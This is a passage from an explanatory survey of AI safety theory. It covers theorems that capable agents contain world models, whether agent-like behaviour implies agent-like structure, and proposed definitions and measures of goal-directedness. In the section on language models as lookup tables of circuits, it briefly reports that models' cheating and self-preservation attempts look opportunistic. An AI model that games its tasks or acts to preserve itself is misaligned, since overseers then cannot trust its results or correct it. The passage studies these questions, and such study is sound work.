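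Other wording in the paper is stronger. The abstract states that the agent "must have learned" a predictive model, but a table filled in by luck would satisfy the theorem without having learned anything. The conference proceedings list the work as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and "need" suggests that the agent uses its model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning no way to train an agent to be general without it learning how the environment works. This is reasonable if it means that a successful agent's behavior must reflect the transition probabilities, however its makers trained it. It doesn't follow that they must build a separate predictor into it.

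The paper also argues that a capable neural network must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers it computes while running, because these determine its policy. This is true of the activations across all goals taken together. But for any one goal, the network has to produce only one answer, just as a person using the table has to read only one entry. A researcher who examines the network during a single task might therefore find no model of the whole environment.

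Researchers who look for world models inside networks usually search for a map from activations to features of the world, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. The method of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when the network's internals are secret. But it can miss knowledge that the other approach would find. For example, an agent with an accurate model but a faulty planner might choose badly, and its choices would not reveal that model.

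The recovered model describes the real environment, not what the agent believes about it. To recover the agent's beliefs, one can instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same algorithm then returns that model, but only under the assumption that the agent has one.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some questions about the environment open. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to two lamps, each with two buttons and a hidden coin toss. Either button turns the first lamp on if the coin lands heads. On the second lamp, one button works for heads and the other for tails. Every button turns its lamp on with probability 1/2, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if a lamp has just come on, the other button would also have worked on the first lamp and would have failed on the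 second. An agent can be optimal for every goal in the theorem without its policy distinguishing the two lamps.

### Agents that fall short of the premise

Real agents are unlikely to meet the premise for every goal up to a useful depth, because an agent that completely fails at one achievable goal has a failure rate of 1. The proof needs only the either-or goals, and only about as many of them per transition as there are attempts. But with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 25 attempts for each would still mean about 50,000 goals.

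Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents don't satisfy the premise. They randomly generated one environment of this size, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then used a simplified version of their algorithm to recover a world model from each agent's answers. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average errors show that the recovered models were still fairly accurate.

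| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much less for agents with little experience than for those with a lot, probably because deeper goals reveal an agent's estimates more precisely but can't correct them. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the smallest error in the table.

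However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one built an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model we already know is there, even from an agent that sometimes fails. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model also encode one.

Nayebi proves a version of the theorem in which only the *average* failure rate over the either-or goals has to be low, a premise that is easier to meet and to check. With an average failure rate of 0.02 and 2,500 attempts, one form of the bound limits the average error to about 0.065, apart from a small correction. The bound never falls below the average failure rate, because an agent with an average failure rate of 2 percent could give worthless answers about a few transitions, however deep the goals are. In the original theorem, greater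 depth can make up for any failure rate below 1.

We can also expect less of the agent and conclude less about its model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out a set of instructions in language must have *partial* world models, which cover only the relevant situations and actions. A robot that reliably picks up a block when its hand is next to it must encode what happens in that case, but it need not encode what happens if it closes its hand on the far side of the room. In tests with a simulated robot arm, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones. Language models supplied the predictions, so these tests are evidence that partial models are useful, but not that capable agents contain them.

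Harwood and colleagues make a different complaint about the premise, that the goals feel unnatural. Few people would ask a robot to go through a door at most seven times out of ten. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough to prove the result, but it is not yet known whether ordinary tasks would be.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. An agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would then reveal nothing. The bound is also looser for agents that randomize. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 attempts, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

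Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. Each goal offers a choice between a number of successes in a row and a number of failures in a row. With the sticky door, an optimal robot would choose to try for three successes (probability 0.34) over one failure (0.3), but one failure over four successes (0.24). These two choices alone put the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72. The experiment by Richens and colleagues already used goals of this kind.

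Cifuentes's version extends the claim to hidden states. The agent receives only observations, which may not reveal the state, but the goals still refer to the states. Even if every state looks the same, an optimal agent's choices reveal all the transition probabilities. The agent only has to choose the right alternative with its first action and can then move at random forever. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may never know whether it has succeeded.

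This also shows how little the either-or goals require. An agent that looked up its first action in a table and then chose the rest by tossing a coin would achieve all of them as well as any agent could. It would fail at other goals, such as switching ten times in a row, but the proof doesn't use those. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if agents were penalized for slowness. The result does fail if the goals refer only to observations, because an agent in a world where everything looks the same then has nothing to learn.

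Nayebi instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future *observations*. Simple bets aren't enough to reveal these predictions. Suppose a light in a sealed box is permanently red or permanently blue, and red is more likely. The best bet is on red whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and repeated looks don't help because they all show the same color. But we can offer the agent a choice between betting on red and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15, 25, ..., and 95 percent, an optimal agent's choices reveal the probability of red to within 0.05. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the differently priced tickets offered to the trader after the weather forecast.

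Nayebi also proves a result about what an agent must remember. Suppose a robot sees a clue about the light before a door closes. The clue makes red either 75 or 25 percent likely, but afterward the robot sees the same closed door in both cases. If both clues leave its memory in the same state, the robot must bet the same way after each, and its average failure rate is at least 1/3. A robot that does better must therefore remember which clue it saw.

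This result comes closer to a claim about what is inside the agent. Like Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, though, it rules out rocks but not lookup tables, because "memory" here means any summary of the history that determines the agent's choices.

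## The claim that agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure

Some AI safety researchers suspect that, outside contrived cases, anything that behaves like an agent also has the inner structure of one. A lookup table can encode a world model, in the sense of the theorem about general agents, without ever planning. The claim has content because a table that behaves like an agent would make it false. But such tables are possible, so the claim needs a restriction that excludes them.

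### A machine that stores conversations

The best-known table of this kind comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), though Claude Shannon and John McCarthy proposed a similar one in 1956. Block argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

People can type only a limited number of letters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which the second speaker always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way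 for the rest of the hour.

The machine is more than a recording of one conversation, because it would have responded just as sensibly to different remarks. Block still thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Similarly, someone could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. In his view, Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, but not if they worked like this machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument and claims that the evidence that the machine lacks intelligence is its linguistic behavior, not its internal process.

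Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person speaks 20 times and chooses among 1,000 sentences each time, the programmers have to prepare for 10^60 conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which needs only a possible counterexample to a definition, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a real system is a lookup table.

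### What counts as structure

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth gave a more specific version, the conjecture that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. *Agent structure problem* calls this conjecture "pre-formal" and reports that Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it.

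*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair et al., 2024) proposes that an agent has three parts. Its world model starts with little information and improves as observations come in. Its planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The agent then uses a representation of its values to pick the best outcome, and takes the action that leads to it. Block's machine has none of these parts.

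Agent-like structure may be hard to find even in a system that plans. Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's essay, describes a program that starts with a rough plan and keeps adjusting it. At each step it samples several models of the world, checks how well each fits the evidence, and changes the plan slightly to do better in them, giving more weight to the models that fit well. Flint argues that it eventually arrives at the same plan as a program that first works out what the world is like. But it never stores an overall picture of the world, so nobody would find one in its machine code.

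Altair and colleagues outline what a theorem might look like. We choose a set of environments and a set of policies, run every policy in every environment for some number of steps, and keep only the policies that perform nearly as well as possible. We then measure how much agent structure those policies have. Ideally, a formula would use a policy's size, running time and performance to give the minimum amount of structure it must have. They point out that a formula that always gave zero would be correct but would exclude nothing. They hope for one that rises toward the structure of an ideal agent as the runs get longer, the required performance increases and the permitted size shrinks. They haven't proved such a result, and they don't yet call it a conjecture because most of its terms are still undefined.

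Lookup tables are the obvious obstacle to this claim. For any policy that performs well, some table gives the same action after every sequence of observations, so no standard of performance can distinguish the two.

### Where the table came from

Garrabrant replies that a giant table may not be a direct counterexample, because producing it might require an agent. In the longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture can be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last option covers a program that prints all possible tables, since someone still has to find a good table in the output.

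Block's machine fits this version, since its programmers were agents. So does one of Flint's examples, a computer that waits 24 hours and then runs a script that takes over many other computers. The computer has no world model, but the person who wrote the script did. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, argued that we have to include this person because hardly any possible state of a computer contains such a script. Flint answered that hardly any arrangement of atoms is a programmer either. The script is much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to arise by chance.

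Evolution is a more serious difficulty because it produces such systems. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest without any obvious central planner. Natural selection shaped the colony by keeping whichever variants reproduced, without predicting what any mutation would do.

Garrabrant was inclined to define agent-like architecture broadly enough to include evolution, but this makes the claim much weaker. If any process that keeps what works is a search, and anything correlated with the environment is a world model, then nearly every system that reliably hits a target has both somewhere in its history. The claim would exclude little more than lucky accidents, such as a table filled in by coin tosses that happens to be right.

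Placing the agent in the past also changes what we learn about the present system. The script stops working once someone fixes the flaw it exploits, whereas an agent could look for another flaw. Wentworth had meant to require this kind of robustness from the start, and added the requirement when a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that it was missing. Ruthenis's example is a thermostat that can keep a room at the right temperature even while a hostile human civilization tries to cool it down. An ordinary thermostat isn't that robust, so the claim no longer implies that it plans.

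### A limit on size

Altair and colleagues suggest excluding tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, it needs 2,097,150 rows for 20 steps and about 2.5 × 10^30 for 100 steps.

A lookup table can be much longer than a program that gives the same answers. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A table of the parities of all 20-bit strings needs 2^20, or 1,048,576, one-bit entries, even if it stores only the answers in a fixed order. The Python expression `bin(x).count('1')%2` computes the parity by counting the 1s, and it is 19 characters long, or 152 bits. These figures leave out the software that runs the program and the instructions for reading the table. For 40-bit strings, the table needs about 1.1 trillion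 entries, while the program stays the same.

A 1,000-bit system that gives the right parity for all 20-bit strings can't be a plain table. For strings of up to seven bits, though, the table has at most 128 entries and is shorter than the parity program. A size limit excludes tables only when the system has to handle many more inputs than it has room to store.

Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, derives a limit for tables that store both inputs and outputs, even when they use the best possible code. Common entries should get short codes and rare ones long codes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. If the table has M cells in total, and a particular entry fills n of them, that entry's code should have about log₂(M/n) bits. The smallest possible size is then

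sum over distinct entries of n × log₂(M/n)

A parity table that also stores its inputs has 2,097,152 cells. Each input appears once and needs 21 bits, while each of the two answers fills a quarter of the cells and needs 2 bits each time it appears. The total is about 24 million bits. The earlier figure is far smaller because a table that uses each input as an address doesn't have to store the inputs. Harwood's limit therefore covers only tables that contain their inputs.

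The formula also shows how much testing we need. Suppose a black box contains a million-bit program, and every input and output in our test is different. After about 31,400 correct answers, a table of this kind would need more than a million bits, so the box must contain something else. As Harwood notes, this need not be the function we had in mind, because a different function might give the same answers on everything we tested.

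One commenter asked why this matters, since calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replied that the difference matters for untested inputs. A program that computes the function has an answer for inputs that a finite table doesn't list. The commenter still thought that knowing *which* algorithm a system uses is nearly always more informative than knowing whether it is a table. For example, learning that the parity program isn't a table reveals very little about how it works.

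### Small systems that don't plan

The parity program has no world model, goals or search process. A system that succeeds on far more inputs than it could store must exploit some regularity in the task, but that regularity may be simple enough for a fixed rule to capture.

This is also true of tasks that look more like agency. Altair and colleagues give the example of mazes without loops, where a policy that keeps to the left wall always reaches the end. A ten-by-ten grid allows more than 10^42 such mazes, so no feasible table could have a row for each one, but the wall-following rule fits in a few lines of code. If the mazes can have loops, the policy can go in circles forever. Altair and colleagues therefore want a diverse set of environments, hoping that simple rules will fail in some of them and planners won't.

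Limits on size and limits on time can favor different structures. A commenter on Harwood's essay describes a program that can check whether an answer is right but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible answer. This program is short and does search, but it may be extremely slow, while a lookup table is fast but long. A size limit alone may therefore favor blind search, which isn't the kind of planning the conjecture is about.

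Flint suggests that pressure for speed could produce a world model. Suppose a computer sends out simple robots every day and builds the next day's robots by copying the most successful ones. It is hard to say where this system has a world model. To speed it up, an engineer could train a program to predict how well a robot design will do, then search for designs with high predicted success. The predictor is clearly a world model, and the search is planning. But Flint doubts that every process for choosing actions will end up with this architecture, which may just be the one human engineers prefer. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of a planner has to keep its modeling and planning separate.

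### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) applies this question to large language models (LLMs). The language models of early 2026 were very capable, especially with tools and room to write notes, but they didn't seem to pursue goals as ruthlessly as the essay's writer would have predicted in 2019. The writer suggests this is because a language model is a huge collection of small programs, or circuits, and mostly selects and combines them without planning.

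Part of the evidence is about depth, the number of calculations that have to happen one after another. GPT-3, an early large model, represents each token (a word or word fragment) by 12,288 numbers. Multiplying and adding that many numbers takes only about 14 rounds if the additions happen in pairs, so each operation involves many calculations but few sequential steps. The essay also relies on mathematical work on superposition, in which a network performs more computations than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The remaining evidence is informal. When models struggle with a problem, they often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure. Their cheating and attempts at self-preservation also look opportunistic rather than part of larger plans.

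Large language models are too small to plausibly be plain tables of prompts and answers. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 prompts of just four tokens, and a table with a one-token answer to each would need about six million times as much space as the model. Most of those prompts are nonsense, but there are even more sensible prompts of a few dozen words.

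This argument doesn't apply to the essay's table, because its entries are circuits, which compute their answers. Harwood discusses similar hybrids. To square the last digit of a number, for example, a program can work out the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. The program handles infinitely many numbers, although part of it is a table. We therefore can't tell from a language model's size whether it is a collection of circuits.

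Several commenters accept the description but deny that it makes models less agent-like. Ordinary computers consist of very simple logic gates, and the right combination can run any program, including a planner. One commenter thinks the human brain also produces each thought by fairly crude mechanisms, and people achieve impressive things by combining thoughts. Models can do the same when they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The essay concedes that this "chain of thought" allows far more steps in sequence and that it hasn't worked out the consequences. It argues that the token passed from one step to the next is a severe bottleneck, since a token carries only about ten bits. But other commenters point out that later steps can also use the network's internal activity from earlier ones, which contains much more information.

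Another dispute is about the number of circuits. The essay makes an "extremely speculative" guess that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion, and that safety training could check nearly all of them and remove the bad ones. According to one reply, this greatly overestimates superposition, because the circuits have to fit into the network's parameters. A quadrillion circuits would have a thousandth of a parameter each. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which constructs such networks explicitly, also requires the circuits to have fewer parameters in total than the network. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, the number of parameters must grow at least slightly faster than the number of features computed.

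A smaller number of circuits would be easier to check individually, but their combinations could still be too many to check. A million circuits can form 10^18 chains of three, and harmless circuits could form a harmful chain. The essay's optimism about safety is justified only if the behavior of the combinations follows from the behavior of the parts, and the essay gives little evidence that it does.

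Other work also favors mixtures of mechanisms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that a combination of rules of thumb predicts models' quantity comparisons better than alternative accounts do, but notes that such rules and exact calculation may coexist in one model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hierarchy of mechanisms, with retrieving memorized text near the bottom. An earlier essay, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, proposes that networks consist of many simple learned rules, but states that this doesn't rule out search or planning.

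*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) instead makes the behavioral claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. How much this excludes depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. If it means "identical", every correct answer to a new question refutes the theory. If we may decide after each success that something in the training data was similar enough, nothing can refute it. The theory also predicts that a task's rarity matters more for a model's success than for a person's, which is easier to test. One could compare how much worse models and people play when they switch from chess to "chmess", a version with slightly different rules.

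## Definitions of optimization and goal-directedness

A proof that agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure needs a definition of agent-like behavior. A definition isn't true or false in the way a theorem's conclusion is, but it can be too broad and include rocks, or too narrow and exclude some systems that clearly pursue goals.

### With and without the system

Under one proposed definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objects that a water bottle's cap meets this definition. Without the cap, much of the water would spill or evaporate, so the cap would count as optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object made to keep the water in. The definition also fails the rock test in the two-room world. A system that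 never moves would count as optimizing time in Left if we put it there, because it spends all its time in Left, while a coin-tosser would spend only about half.

Some definitions exclude the cap by requiring that a goal describe the system more simply than physics does. Filan's other counterexample, the liver, is harder to exclude this way because livers are complicated. A person without a working liver would die and earn nothing, and hardly any change to how the liver works would make its owner richer. The liver therefore optimizes its owner's bank balance by the definition. Filan thinks a better definition would refer to the algorithm inside the system, which would also let programmers check for optimization before they run a program.

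A commenter suggested that the cap and the liver are at least products of something that optimizes. Filan replied that, under the commenter's version, the Earth's crust would also be a product of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust.

The definition also misses real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The argument adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility in which someone decides to commit a murder and does so, unaware that a chip in their brain would otherwise have forced them to. The murderer seems responsible despite having had no alternative.

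Suppose a good amateur is playing Go and choosing moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to the amateur, the Go master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if the amateur vanishes or starts playing badly. If the amateur wins 70 percent of these games and Shin would win 99 percent, removing the amateur makes a win more likely, so by the definition the amateur isn't optimizing for a win and may even be optimizing for a loss.

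One reply is that an amateur who cared only about the result would let Shin play, so the real goal must be something like winning without help. This reply needs a limit on which goals we may attribute, because otherwise we can describe anyone as optimizing for exactly what they do. Requiring goals to be simple would help, but we could still misidentify the goals of agents with false beliefs. Suppose a woman who loves paintings regularly presses a button that destroys them, because she has excellent evidence that it creates them. If we look only at results, the simplest goal that fits is destroying paintings. To identify her actual goal, we also have to know what she believes.

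### Targets and basins

Flint's definition treats the optimizer and whatever it acts on as one system, rather than comparing the world with and without the optimizer. An optimizing system tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way.

| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | Does it recover? | Optimizing system? |
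|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | ball anywhere in the valley | ball at the bottom | yes, after a push | yes, weakly |
| Capped bottle | water inside | water inside | no, escaped water doesn't return | no |
| Room with a thermostat | 10 to 30 degrees | 19 to 21 degrees | yes, after someone briefly opens a window | yes |

The cap doesn't meet the definition because its target set is no smaller than its basin. A rock on a beach and a doorstop fail for the same reason, although a doorstop counts as a good regulator. The definition also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and moving billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if one is nudged. Filan thinks the definition handles the Go example well, at least against a weaker opponent, because the amateur can steer many different positions toward a win.

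However, the definition seems to leave out some optimizers. A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate qualifies, since it recovers if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. A program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one pass has no estimate to correct, yet it solves the same kind of problem.

The definition has more serious trouble with the relabeling test. Suppose we add a dial with ten positions to the two-room world, and the dial returns to zero after every step. The world now has 20 configurations, and a system that always stays in its room moves them all into two. It now counts as an optimizing system, though its own behavior hasn't changed. Flint requires a description of the physical system, which rules out imaginary dials, but the same physical system can be described in several ways. If we describe a metal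 bar by the temperature at each point, the temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and the bar seems to qualify. But nearly all arrangements of the bar's atoms correspond to even temperatures, so the target set isn't small if we count those arrangements instead. One critic argued that no closed physical system meets the definition when we count arrangements of atoms, because entropy doesn't decrease.

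Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley and a robot guarding it form a more robust system than the ball alone, because the ball reaches the bottom even if someone builds a barrier in its way. Systems also differ in how easily a tiny change can give them a new target. Turning a dial changes a thermostat's target, whereas changing where the ball settles requires digging a new valley.

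### What the thermostat tells us

People disagree about whether a thermostat has goals, which makes it useful for testing definitions. If a definition of "optimizer" includes the thermostat, then being an optimizer doesn't imply that a system would invent a new way to reach its target when the usual one fails, because a thermostat wouldn't do so if someone disconnected the heater. If a definition excludes the thermostat, it has to include a condition that the thermostat fails, and that condition is the definition's additional content.

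McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued for including the thermostat in a theory of belief. He held that it is sometimes correct to attribute beliefs and wants to a machine, if we do so conservatively. A thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or fine. McCarthy thought such attributions are easiest to understand for machines whose workings we know, but most useful for those we understand poorly. He compared the thermostat's place in a theory of belief to that of the numbers 1 and 2 in arithmetic. We hardly need arithmetic for numbers that small, but a number system without them would be awkward.

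In Dennett's intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to Dennett, any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses a stricter test, which attributes a goal to a system only when no single mechanical explanation covers the same behavior. A thermostat "tries" to keep a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but its behavior is also covered by the rule that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, so Bennett rejects the goal. An animal looking for food is different, according to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, because it looks in many ways and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A heating system that could also close windows, order fuel and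 call an engineer would be a better candidate for having a goal, because "it keeps the room warm" would unite actions with quite different mechanisms.

This requirement adds content but makes the answer depend on which mechanical explanations we know. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that AI safety researchers ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information they have, instead of debating whether it *is* one.

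### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine what follows if an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. They describe the system by how it would respond, perhaps randomly, to every sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that the system "believes" it is in, and a success signal that the system may be unable to see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behavior maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once in that imagined environment, whatever environment the system is really in.

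Every system has at least one such interpretation, because all behavior is optimal when success is impossible, just as it is when every reward is zero. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which systems are the *only* optimal ones for some attributed environment, and prove that these are exactly the deterministic systems.

Every deterministic system qualifies, for much the same reason as in the corrected version of Shah's construction. Suppose each step has a 1/2 chance of success until the system departs from its policy, and no chance afterward. The system then acts as if it believed it must behave exactly as it does or fail forever. Random policies don't qualify, just as no reward function made the coin-tosser the only optimal system in the two-room world.

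The claim that a system is uniquely optimal for some goal passes the random-policy test but fails the rock, lookup-table and thermostat tests. McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for the idea that optimal agents have special features that an observer could detect in their behavior. They suspect that the belief they construct is rarely useful for explaining real behavior, but their framework doesn't yet rank some attributions above others.

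Limits on memory can make a random policy uniquely optimal. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. A fixed rule never works, since she either takes the first exit or misses both. If she tosses a fair coin at each exit, she takes the second with probability 1/4, and any other probability of turning off does worse.

### How well does a goal predict behavior?

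In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. MEG is a way to quantify Dennett's point that treating a system as an agent is more useful in some cases than in others.

We begin by choosing which decisions to study and what the goal may depend on. For each goal, we then construct a range of model agents that pursue it with different degrees of success. Each is as random as possible for its level of success, so the model assumes nothing else about the agent. For a single decision, the model agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

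e^(β × expected utility of the action)

With β at 0, it chooses at random. As β grows, it takes the best action more reliably, and with a negative β it works against the goal. Finally, we pick the value of β that best predicts the real system. The score is

average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions)]

with natural logarithms. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

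In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model agent also does so with probability 0.8. The log probability of its predictions averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, while random guesses average log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

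Suppose the system in the two-room world starts in either room with equal probability and takes one action, either staying or switching. We can let its goal depend on the room it ends up in, on the action, or on both the starting room and the action.

| Policy | Goals about the final room | Goals about the action | Goals about both the starting room and the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
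| Always stay | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The coin-tosser always scores 0. Of the deterministic policies, "go left" gets the highest possible score for goals about the final room, because the goal "be in Left" predicts its action perfectly, while "always stay" scores 0, because it ends in each room half the time. So with goals about rooms, MEG passes the rock test but fails the thermostat test, because "go left" behaves like a thermostat and no planner could score higher.

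Using goals about actions reverses the results, and relabeling the actions "go to Left" and "go to Right" would reverse them again. With goals about both the starting room and the action, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest leaving a system's own actions out of its possible goals. They warn, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. But if we leave out a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low.

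The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. If "always stay" starts in Left 90 percent of the time, it also ends there 90 percent of the time and scores 0.37 for goals about the final room. The rock now seems moderately goal-directed because it usually starts in Left.

MEG also doesn't distinguish ends from means. If a system's actions affect some outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. For example, a shopkeeper whose decisions affect profits only through sales will score at least as high for pursuing sales as for pursuing profits.

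MacDermott and colleagues computed the score for an agent that crosses a small windy grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Achieving an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more policies achieve it. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted that behavior well. For the one-square goal, the search gave a slightly lower score than the true goal did (34.3 against 37.8), which shows that such a search may miss the best goal.

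### For how many goals is the behavior optimal?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different approach. MEG looks for the one goal that best predicts a policy, while their measure depends on how often random goals lead to that policy. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward function and then an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

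probability of getting the policy from a random reward / probability of getting it directly

In the two-room world, each of the four deterministic policies has probability 1/4 if we pick a policy directly. The table gives the ratio for exactly optimal policies when we draw each reward uniformly and independently.

| Policy | Rewards on the room entered | Rewards on room and action, next step only | Rewards on room and action, long-run average |
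|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Go left | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Go right | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |

"Always stay" scores 0 in the last column because a farsighted agent would leave the less rewarding room, and the two rooms almost never have exactly equal rewards for staying. If only the next step matters, each action is equally likely to be best in each room, so the measure can't distinguish between the policies. Like MEG, the measure therefore depends on which goals we consider, and also on how probable we make each one.

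Listing all policies is impossible in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If they train it on equal numbers of policies from each method and it assigns a 2/3 probability that a policy came from a random reward, the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. To favor simple goals, they also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero for most states or transitions.

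In tests on 10,000 small random worlds, the most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores stayed less often. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring its predictions either on every token or on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier that read the network's internal activity could broadly tell these models apart, even when the classifier had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows only that the training method detectably changes the network's internal activity, since predicting one token instead of all of them doesn't obviously give a model a goal about the world.

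### Tests of language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

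In one test of goal-directedness, models had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set of three to five, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Each model was first tested on how accurately it could measure a single block. Its errors were then used to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulation predicts 18 and the model's towers average 17, its score is 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimeters predicted. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

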